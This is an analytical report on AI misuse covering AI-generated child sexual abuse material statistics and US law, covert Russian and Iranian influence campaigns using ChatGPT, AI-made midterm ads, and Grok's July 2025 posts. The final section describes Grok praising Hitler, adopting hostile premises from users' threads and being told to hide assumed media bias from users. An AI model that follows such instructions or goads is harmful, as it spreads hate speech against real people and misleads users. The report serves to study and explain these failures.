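The 2024 figure for images is calculated from the 2025 total. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos combined in 2025, 14% more than the year before. That puts the 2024 total at about 7,040, nearly all still images. The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, which the headlines about record levels don't mention.

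An increase in videos more than offset the fall. The IWF found two in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025 (IWF, *Number of AI videos of child sexual abuse increases sharply*, 2025), then another 2,157 by the end of that year. Reports rose by 154% (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026), but a report usually concerns one web address, which can hold a single picture or thousands. AI material therefore grew by 14%, 154% or 26,385% in the same year, depending on the unit counted.

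The newest figures cover only still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares the 6,310 images from the first half of 2026 with 4,512 for all of 2025, slightly below the total in the IWF's annual data. The comparison overstates the growth because 2025 was a low year for still images. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the total for the year will be about 12,600, roughly 80% more than in 2024.

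In 2025, AI material still made up only 1% of the 449,298 criminal images and 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF recorded.

The AI videos were more severe than the others. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* puts 65% of them in Category A, compared with 43% of videos made without AI. AI images were more often in Category A than other images (23% against 15%), but also more often in Category C (64% against 50%), so fewer were in Category B. (IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives the Category A figures as 33% and 23%, without explaining the difference.) The IWF thinks offenders are using AI to make more extreme material than they could otherwise get. That is plausible for videos, but the mix of categories also depends on where analysts look, and one person can produce many pictures of the same child.

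All these figures cover only what a small team found. People also make and keep such images on their own devices or exchange them over encrypted services, where the IWF can't see them. The estimate that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children isn't comparable with these counts of confirmed criminal images.

### Lone offenders, sellers, blackmailers and classmates

Offenders generally run or adapt a model privately, or use AI to alter photographs of real children.

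The Justice Department alleges that Steven Anderegg of Holmen, Wisconsin, working alone, used an image generator to make thousands of realistic sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor. His case had not gone to trial by August 2026, when an appeals court ruled on one of the charges.

In October 2024 a British judge at Bolton Crown Court sentenced Hugh Nelson, then 27, to 18 years in prison. Customers in online chatrooms had sent Nelson ordinary photographs of children they knew, and he used software with AI functions to turn these into abuse images. He earned about £5,000 in 18 months. Police caught him after he offered to make an undercover officer a new figure of a child for £80. They also had messages in which he encouraged other people to rape children.

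Nelson pleaded guilty to offences that included encouraging the rape of a child under 13, attempting to incite a boy under 16 into sexual activity, and making and distributing indecent images. His 18-year sentence is a poor guide to what a court would impose for AI images alone, because it also covered the first two offences.

Other sellers work on a larger scale. IWF analysts have found subscription sites where customers can generate pictures of a chosen child. Some of the pictures are clearly modelled on known abuse victims. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, supported forces from 19 countries in Operation Cumberland, which targeted a group that distributed wholly AI-generated material. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. Europol said the lack of national laws on such images had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

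Blackmailers can now use AI to threaten a child who has never sent anyone a nude picture. *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender made a fake one, then used it to demand real ones. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports a day of sexual blackmail for money in 2025, but it doesn't say how many involved AI.

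Some offenders are children. The IWF describes a Romanian pupil who used AI to make nude images of 11 classmates, and a 2024 wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea that affected more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military. More than 80% of the people South Korean police arrested over the deepfakes were teenagers.

British children can report sexual pictures of themselves through the Report Remove service. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025. Of the reports it acted on, 268 involved confirmed abuse material (ESCB). The 420 reports include pictures that people may have edited without AI (CADE, *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*).

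NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-made material in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the child knew the offender. But police can identify a child much more easily when the offender is a relative or classmate, so the count may under-represent offenders who are strangers.

### Why 1.5 million reports did not mean 1.5 million images

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, to which American companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation. Reports marked as involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the increase in 2025 came from one company checking its training data.

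Amazon scans pictures and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models. It compares each file with known abuse material, and removes and reports any match. Finding an old photograph in a training set is very different from generating a new image, but NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox for both.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes the confusion that followed. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the Internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, or 78%. A Senate press release then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading. The error lasted until January 2026, when Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. In The Star's reprint of the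 Bloomberg story, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called Amazon's volume "really an outlier".

Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in April that people had since reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from its scan and confirmed abuse material in only 4,376. The other 1,093,671 (99.6%) were false alarms, and Amazon withdrew them. It had deliberately set the scan to flag doubtful matches.

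NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the remaining reports for 2025. The shares below are of the 1.5 million:

| What the report concerned | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1,098,047 | 73% |
| Other suspected material in training data | 12,000 | 1% |
| Users putting an abuse file through an AI tool without a written prompt | 145,000 | 10% |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a written prompt | 30,000 | 2% |
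| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 | 0.2% |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 | 9% |
| Not covered by the published categories | About 72,000 | 5% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others from 1.5 million, and rounding may account for some of it.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI material. This total is the sum of the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 reports, so about four-fifths of it comes from the 145,000, the least clear category. NCMEC says in one place that these reports involve users altering abuse files and in another that they involve users who "engage or alter" them, which might include someone who only uploaded a file to a chatbot. Only about 7,000 reports clearly concern people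 who made or had AI-generated material.

Pfefferkorn went too far the other way in concluding that there had never been a massive increase. Excluding the reports from Amazon's scan, between 330,000 and 400,000 remain for 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024, so the comparable figure for that year is between 36,000 and 67,000, depending on how many of Amazon's reports carried the AI label. Reports from everyone else therefore rose between five and eleven times. Better reporting by companies could explain part of that rise, but nobody can say how much.

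Counting files instead of reports avoids some of these problems. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had labelled only about 11,000. Anyone relying on the companies' file labels would have underestimated the amount of AI material, whereas the checkbox on reports led people to overestimate it.

### Harm when nobody photographed the abuse

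Many AI images show real children. The IWF has found adapted models that reproduce the likeness of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, but strangers can use these models to make new images of her as a child. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors of recorded abuse said they constantly feared being recognised. The survey predates these tools, but new images give survivors more reason for that fear.

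Realistic AI images of abuse can harm real children by misleading investigators, who study abuse images to identify and find the child. Investigators can end up searching for a child who doesn't exist, or they might dismiss a photograph of a real child in danger as synthetic. The IWF warns of both errors but doesn't give a number for either. AI images make up 1% of its total, so the main harm so far probably comes from the doubt that each realistic image creates rather than from the volume. Defendants can exploit the same doubt by claiming that a genuine recording is AI-made.

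The IWF also argues that viewing such material makes people more likely to abuse children. It cites a Finnish nonprofit's survey of 5,171 people, in which 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material. The survey is weak evidence about AI because it dates from 2021, before realistic AI images were common, and because people who already intend to abuse children may also be more likely to seek out the material. The opposite theory, that AI images could give offenders a harmless substitute, also lacks good evidence.

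### The American dispute over wholly synthetic images

Britain bans all of this material, but American courts have to reconcile any ban with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Three Supreme Court rulings set the limits:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that the state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. (Obscenity is, roughly, offensive sexual material without serious value, and the state can punish people for distributing it.)
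- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for sexual images of actual children.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a broad federal ban on "virtual" child pornography, because nobody had abused a child to make it.

Anderegg's lawyers relied on the first and third of these. A trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images at home but let stand the charges of producing them, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld it (ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg*). The three judges were unanimous, and their ruling covers AI images that don't depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. Images with a real child's face are treated differently, because the 2002 ruling left a separate ban on them in place.

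Supporters of a ban on possession say that AI has changed the facts. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States v. Anderegg*, acknowledged that AI can now produce images "virtually indistinguishable" from photographs of real abuse, which complicates the distinctions the Supreme Court made. Prosecutors may struggle to prove that the child in a picture is real, and offenders can use the images to groom children. Some models were also trained on photographs of real abuse, so an apparently synthetic picture may still derive from images of a real victim.

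The Supreme Court rejected the arguments about grooming and proof in 2002. It held that the government can't ban speech just because it might encourage a crime, or suppress lawful images to make unlawful ones easier to prosecute. A ban on private possession comes close to punishing people for their thoughts, which was the concern in *Stanley*.

The Court also reasoned in 2002 that if virtual images were indistinguishable from photographs, few people would risk prison by abusing children to make real ones. That prediction now looks weak because, although realistic AI images are easy to make, 99% of the criminal images the IWF recorded in 2025 were not identified as AI-made, and offenders use pictures of real victims to make new ones. This undermines one of the Court's reasons for striking down the ban, but not its main point about punishing speech.

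Lower courts can't overrule the Supreme Court. A concurring opinion in Anderegg's case accepted the result but asked for new guidance, according to *7th Circuit* (Mealey's, 2026). Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, agree that guidance is needed. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the judges in 2002 could not have imagined AI material on this scale and that the Court should reconsider its reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify the law.

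For now, the ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The IWF counts 45 states with their own laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material. Defendants charged with having wholly synthetic images at home are likely to cite Anderegg's case.

Britain's law now also covers the tools, and adapting a model to make such images carries up to five years in prison. The European Union has no uniform ban on the images themselves, and the IWF was still urging it to act in autumn 2026. A proposal from the member states' governments would let people keep AI-made material for personal use, much as the American judges did.

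## Political deception by foreign operators and by election campaigns

People who make political fakes usually want to change what others think of a country, a war or a candidate. This was the most common goal in the misuse cases from 2023 and early 2024 that Marchal and colleagues collected. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, both of which hid who was behind their messages. In the same weeks, American campaigns were openly running AI-made advertisements before the midterm elections of 3 November.

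| Field | Russian campaign | Iranian campaign | US midterm advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Operators in Russia | Unknown operators in Iran, apparently working for hire | Candidates, party committees and allied groups |
| Target | Ukraine's reputation in Latin America; politics in Argentina, Bolivia and elsewhere | Readers of commentary on the US-Iran war | Opposing candidates, and voters |
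| Output | Fake leaked documents and audio scripts; mostly internal reports | Articles, pitches to editors, social media comments | Videos, from background scenes to invented speech |
| Production route | Plain request to a public service | Plain request to a public service | Mostly unknown |
| Spread | Press in Peru and Poland; some official denials | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | $187 million of paid promotion |
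| How it came to light | OpenAI's investigation of its own users | OpenAI's investigation of its own users | Press reports, disclaimers and academic monitoring |
| Attribution | Good for the country, tentative for the organisation | Good for the country, none for the organisation | Good for the sponsor, weak for the tool |

### What ChatGPT wrote and what people wrote

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, names the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" after an invented person called Mia Clark. Posing as Clark, the operators ran the Social Research Center, supposedly a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and hired local researchers on salary. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). *OpenAI says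 it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of this was original research by employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to translate and edit and, less often, to create forgeries, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the forgeries circulated online, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

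The campaign's biggest success began in May 2026 when, by their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima from a fake address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and Moscow has long used that history to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators claimed that several schools complied. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian news report of one such event. A Polish article about the event then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

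It is unclear whether ChatGPT wrote the email. A person could easily have written it, and the hoax depended more on the fake address than on the prose.

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 on the six-point Breakout Scale, the first operation it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020, before he investigated such campaigns for OpenAI. An operation reaches Category 4 when mainstream media pick up its content and Category 5 when a public figure amplifies it. Category 6 involves a policy response or a call for violence.

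One politician's reaction can therefore raise the rating by a whole category, even if few people noticed it. The Polish article that NPR links to appeared in *Myśl Polska*, a nationalist paper often described as pro-Russian, so many of its readers probably needed little persuading.

The operators may belong to Politology, a network that grew out of the operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Wagner mercenary group. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. They also claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology, including an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But OpenAI found that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims are poor evidence of who they are. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific organisation.

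### Seven journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names about the US-Iran conflict to small and medium-sized publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write the pitches to editors, so the arguments may well have been their own. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

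OpenAI didn't name the publications, but reporters found some of them. NPR, citing NBC News, reports that the British site Middle East Monitor had run at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Another persona posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section that anyone can join. Staff don't review posts there before they appear, so a post is much weaker evidence of the operation's success than an article that an editor accepted.

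One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that number measures its potential audience rather than how many people read the articles. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments, which drew few views or replies, only Category 2.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. AI probably made the most difference in the two campaigns by helping the Iranians write articles that editors would accept. The Russians had hired real researchers and mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork.

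OpenAI says that among the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Nimmo told KQED in 2024 that AI could increase the volume of propaganda and improve translations but did not solve the main problem, distribution.

An earlier Russian campaign used a more elaborate front but had less success. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel with an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT users in Russia wrote posts promoting the site, but these typically got few views. OpenAI couldn't determine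 how those users were connected to a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

### What a threat report can and cannot show

The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, which gave OpenAI a running description of their work, including the parts that involved no AI. Linvill said this shortcut "helped get them caught".

An operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have this weakness. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, was running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 instead of relying on Western AI services. The network had opened at least 200 new sites since March.

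Because no AI company can see the requests, investigators have to work from what the network publishes. They can compare website registrations, hosting and page designs, follow the accounts that share the links, and look for text left in by mistake. In 2024 Recorded Future found CopyCop articles that still contained instructions to the model, one of which asked for a conservative slant. A more careful operator would delete these. At best, this work reveals the websites but not the operators' plans, and only hosting companies, domain registrars and social platforms can act on the findings.

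Some operators mix the two methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers a Chinese operation that used locally installed models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian operators who had ChatGPT accounts and were also trying to make videos with other companies' tools. In July 2026, the research group INPACT found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but the group didn't establish any connection with Dark Clark.

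OpenAI's 30 operations are only those it caught on its own service, so the number can't show how common such campaigns are or whether they are increasing. Iranian state propagandists have also used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, according to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026).

These companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns foreign interference in a debate about OpenAI's own industry, and it opens by stating the company's mission to build "democratic AI". That doesn't make the findings wrong, and reporters have confirmed parts of the October report by finding the published articles. But outsiders can't inspect the banned accounts, so they must rely on OpenAI for most of the evidence linking the articles to Iran.

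### How researchers counted the advertisements

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The total appears to continue a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising:

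| When | Advertisements found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | – |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |
| 12 November 2026 | – | $187 million |

The September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The project's researchers followed news reports about AI-made ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looked for AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking. They describe the result as an undercount, since all three searches can easily miss an ad with no label and no obvious flaws. The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

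The spending total covers what sponsors paid to promote the ads, not what they spent on AI. It includes ads made only partly with AI, so an expensive television campaign with one artificial background scene would add more to it than a cheap deepfake shown to a few thousand people. It excludes videos that spread without paid promotion. Fans of Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California, made many of the AI videos that brought him attention, and he shared a number of them, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

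Deck also reports that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. It is hard to believe that the 2024 total was only about $62,000 at most, as that would imply. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a single federal filing from this cycle, for $92,187.50, opposing the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. In July 2023 Politico reported that a group supporting Ron DeSantis for president was spending at least $1 million on an ad with an AI copy of Donald Trump's voice. Spending has certainly grown a lot since 2024, but the multiple is so high mostly because so little spending was counted then.

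Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos, or at least 155 of 220, carried no disclosure. The share among all AI ads is probably higher, because one of Wesleyan's three methods of finding the videos was to search for disclaimers.

Many of these sponsors broke no law. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) notes that no national law requires disclosure and that state laws vary. In Texas, a disclosure bill passed the House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

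### James Talarico's invented commentary

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign arm for Senate races, released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The news site The Slop describes a smiling Talarico in front of a Texas flag, reading out his old social media posts. The posts were real, but between them the fake Talarico adds praise that the candidate never spoke, calling one post "so touching".

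The words "AI GENERATED" appear in small, faint text in a bottom corner of the video. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "hyper-realistic" and noticed only a slight mismatch between sound and picture. Someone watching on a phone could easily miss both the label and the mismatch, and view counts don't measure how many people missed them.

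The video is hard to rebut because it mixes Talarico's real posts with invented commentary. He could truthfully deny the commentary but not the posts, and a detailed denial would repeat the posts to more voters. A fact-checker can't simply call the video false and has to explain which sentences are his.

### Three tests for harm

Some of these outputs deceive people by making a real person appear to say something they didn't, some by hiding who is speaking, and some by making false claims about the world.

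| Output | Invents a real person's words | Hides the author | Makes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian fake leaked documents | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Research by the center's employees | No | Yes | None reported |
| Iranian articles under invented names | No | Yes | Varies |
| Talarico video | Yes, in part | No | Yes, about how he regards his posts |
| AI background scene in an ad | No | No | Depends on the scene |

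The forged documents are the clearest case, because people who believed them were wrong about both the facts and the source. Inventing a person's words is also harmful, even if the person holds roughly those views. Voters are entitled to judge candidates by what they said, and candidates shouldn't have to answer for words an opponent made up.

Hidden authorship is harder to judge. People write under false names for good reasons, such as fear of an employer or a government, and an article by an invented journalist can be accurate. The concealment mattered in the Iranian case because readers would probably have treated an argument about the war differently if they had known it came from a paid campaign in Iran. The same applies to the Social Research Center, although its employees worked in good faith. The harm doesn't depend on AI in either case, and the Russian operators could have hidden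 behind Mia Clark without it.

In the Russian campaign, ChatGPT mainly produced reports to superiors. These helped people who were doing harm, but they fail none of the three tests with respect to the public, because nobody outside the operation was supposed to read them.

### The campaigns' defence and the free-speech objection

Campaigns defend these videos as a new form of an old practice. Political advertisers have always used actors, re-enactments, ominous voice-overs and unflattering photographs, and most viewers expect an attack ad to exaggerate. The NRSC made this argument in October 2025, after it released an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, repeating "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said this to a reporter about his party's strategy during a government shutdown, but no recording was public. The committee said AI was here to stay and its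 critics should adapt.

Using a real quotation is easier to defend than inventing one, but it doesn't justify the tone, expression and repetition that the NRSC's software added, or the commentary attributed to Talarico. The disclaimer helps only if people can read it.

The case against a legal ban is stronger. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a false statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Courts protect political speech most strongly, and a ban would require officials, many of whom belong to one of the competing parties, to decide during an election what counts as deceptive. A ban would also put satirists at risk. The Texas Tribune notes that campaign uses of AI range from animated satire to sophisticated deepfakes, and the line between them isn't always clear.

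A federal judge accepted much of this reasoning in a challenge to a California law on deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice in a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued in 2024. The judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in 2025. The law had exempted labelled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen.

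A narrower rule requiring a short, readable AI label might survive a court challenge, because courts have long allowed similar laws that make political advertisers state who paid for an ad. The rule would have made the Talarico video less deceptive without banning it. It would do nothing about the Russian and Iranian campaigns, whose operators had no intention of identifying themselves.

### Reach and votes

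Nobody has shown that any of these outputs changed the result of an election. OpenAI measures likes, views, subscribers and press coverage, and Wesleyan measures spending, but neither measures changes in what people believe. DiResta writes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. OpenAI found no sign that the Chinese accounts in its June report had shifted opinion on AI.

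FiftyPlusOne points to growing evidence that AI ads can backfire on the campaigns that run them, partly because Americans distrust AI. Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 New York mayoral race, which Mamdani won. Cuomo had other problems, so his defeat is weak evidence that the ads hurt him, and the sponsors who spent $187 million presumably expected a benefit.

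To measure the effect on votes, researchers would have to show an AI-generated ad to one random group of voters and a comparable ad made without AI to another, then check how both groups voted. Even a well-run experiment could miss a small effect that matters in a close race. But as with the Biden robocall, some of the harm from this material doesn't depend on whether it changed votes. The Peruvian school held an event for a Russian propaganda campaign, and Talarico appeared to say things he hadn't said.

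## Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, after xAI had changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot's account on X praised Adolf Hitler and posted a series of slurs about Jews. Some users had goaded it, but others had asked ordinary questions, whereas in the cases described so far someone deliberately used AI to produce harmful output.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Actor | xAI, which wrote the instructions; X users who steered some of the replies |
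| Target | Jews; also named people, including the leaders of Poland and Turkey |
| Output | Text posts |
| Production route | The developer's own instructions, combined with hostile posts that the model received as context |
| Spread | Public at once, as replies on X; nobody has published a count of posts or views |
| How it came to light | X users, the Anti-Defamation League and reporters noticed the same day |
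| Attribution | Certain for the tool and the company; incomplete for the technical cause |

### What Grok posted, and to whom

In early July, floods in Texas killed more than 100 people, including children at a Christian camp. An X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, celebrated the deaths of white children as "future fascists". When a user asked Grok about a woman in a screenshot, it tagged the Steinberg account and called the woman a "radical leftist". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what looks like the video the screenshot came from to TikTok in 2021, so the woman probably had nothing to do with the account.

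Grok then pointed to the surname and added, "Every damn time, as they say." People on the far right use that phrase to suggest that Jews are to blame for whatever has gone wrong. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that the surname was Ashkenazi Jewish and listed offensive stereotypes.

Andrew Torba, founder of the extremist hub and social network Gab, expressed delight at the posts. Under Torba's post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Neo-Nazi accounts got Grok to recommend a second Holocaust. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

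Other users had Grok write violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and policy researcher. Grok also posted obscene abuse in Polish about Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, and insults about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and his late mother.

*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, sampled Grok's replies from August to November 2025 and found that half had 20 views or fewer after two days. The July posts reached more people because far-right figures and then journalists drew attention to them.

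### How standing instructions shape a reply

When someone tags Grok, xAI's software assembles a text for the model to continue. It contains the system prompt, posts from the thread and the user's request. The model works out how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats the process until the reply is finished. The chance of a particular reply can be written as:

P(reply | instructions, thread, request; parameters)

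Training, which sets the numbers inside a model (its parameters), is slow and expensive. A developer can rewrite the model's instructions in minutes, and Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that such a change can quickly alter a model's behaviour without a full update. But the rest of the text given to the model, including a stranger's post earlier in the thread, also affects which words it is likely to produce.

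xAI said it had tested the instructions by ablation, which means removing parts and checking whether the fault goes away. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the original post had already covered.

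None of these three instructions mentions Jews, and they might do no harm in a friendly thread. But the question in Torba's thread already treated Jews as a problem to be dealt with. The instructions made a refusal less likely, because it would have clashed with the thread's tone and would hardly have been engaging. An answer that accepted the premise fitted all three instructions. xAI acknowledged that they had led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused, and to reinforce any hate speech there.

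A different instruction got most of the attention at the time. On Sunday 6 July xAI had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided that they were "well substantiated", as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. That condition is weaker than it looks because it depends on Grok's own assessment of what is substantiated. Another new instruction told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to mention this to users. Together, the two instructions could lead Grok to accept a fringe claim and discount the press reports that contradicted it.

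The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the newspaper's tests of how such edits changed Grok's replies. Before the change, Grok said that right-wing political violence since 2016 had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, which NPR confirms is true. Afterwards it gave the opposite answer. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

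### Testing the 16-hour explanation

xAI published its apology late on Friday 11 July in the United States. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) reproduces much of it. The company blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares the text before the model receives it. The update had restored old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. xAI said it was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

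The dates allow a partial check:

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| Saturday 5 and Sunday 6 | Grok criticises Hollywood and points to "Jewish executives" |
| Sunday 6, 4:01 pm Pacific time | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the published instructions |
| Monday 7, about 11 pm | The update that xAI later blamed takes effect |
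| Tuesday 8 | Grok praises Hitler; xAI withdraws the "politically incorrect" line; text replies stop in the afternoon |
| Tuesday 8, about 3 pm | The 16 hours end |
| Wednesday 9 | xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| Tuesday 15 | xAI restores the "politically incorrect" line |

Much of this fits xAI's explanation. The "politically incorrect" line had been in place for about 31 hours before the update that xAI blamed, and the Hitler posts that reporters documented came after that update. When xAI restored the line a week later, nothing on the same scale followed. That suggests the line wasn't enough by itself to cause the posts, although xAI had replaced the model by then, which could also explain the difference.

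The update blamed for the posts can't explain Grok's remarks about Hollywood, which came before it. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) describes a reply on Saturday about "subversive tropes" in films, after which another user pressed Grok to name the group responsible and it pointed to Jewish executives. Ha (2025), in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, reported this on Sunday, roughly a day or more before the update's 16 hours began. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. The user's leading question may explain some of the difference from June.

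xAI's first statement, on the Tuesday night, also pointed elsewhere. As Electrek's *Elon Musk says Grok is coming to Tesla vehicles* (2025) quotes it, the company said that X's users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved". That may have been loose wording in a hurry, but three days later xAI was ruling out the model as the cause.

xAI began posting Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub in May, after what it called an "unauthorized modification" made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, appears nowhere in the GitHub history. The line may be older than that history, which would fit xAI's description of it as obsolete, but outsiders have only the company's word that Grok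 received it.

Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". That describes its exchanges with neo-Nazi accounts reasonably well, but it poorly describes the case in which a user asked about a screenshot and Grok replied with a remark about a Jewish surname.

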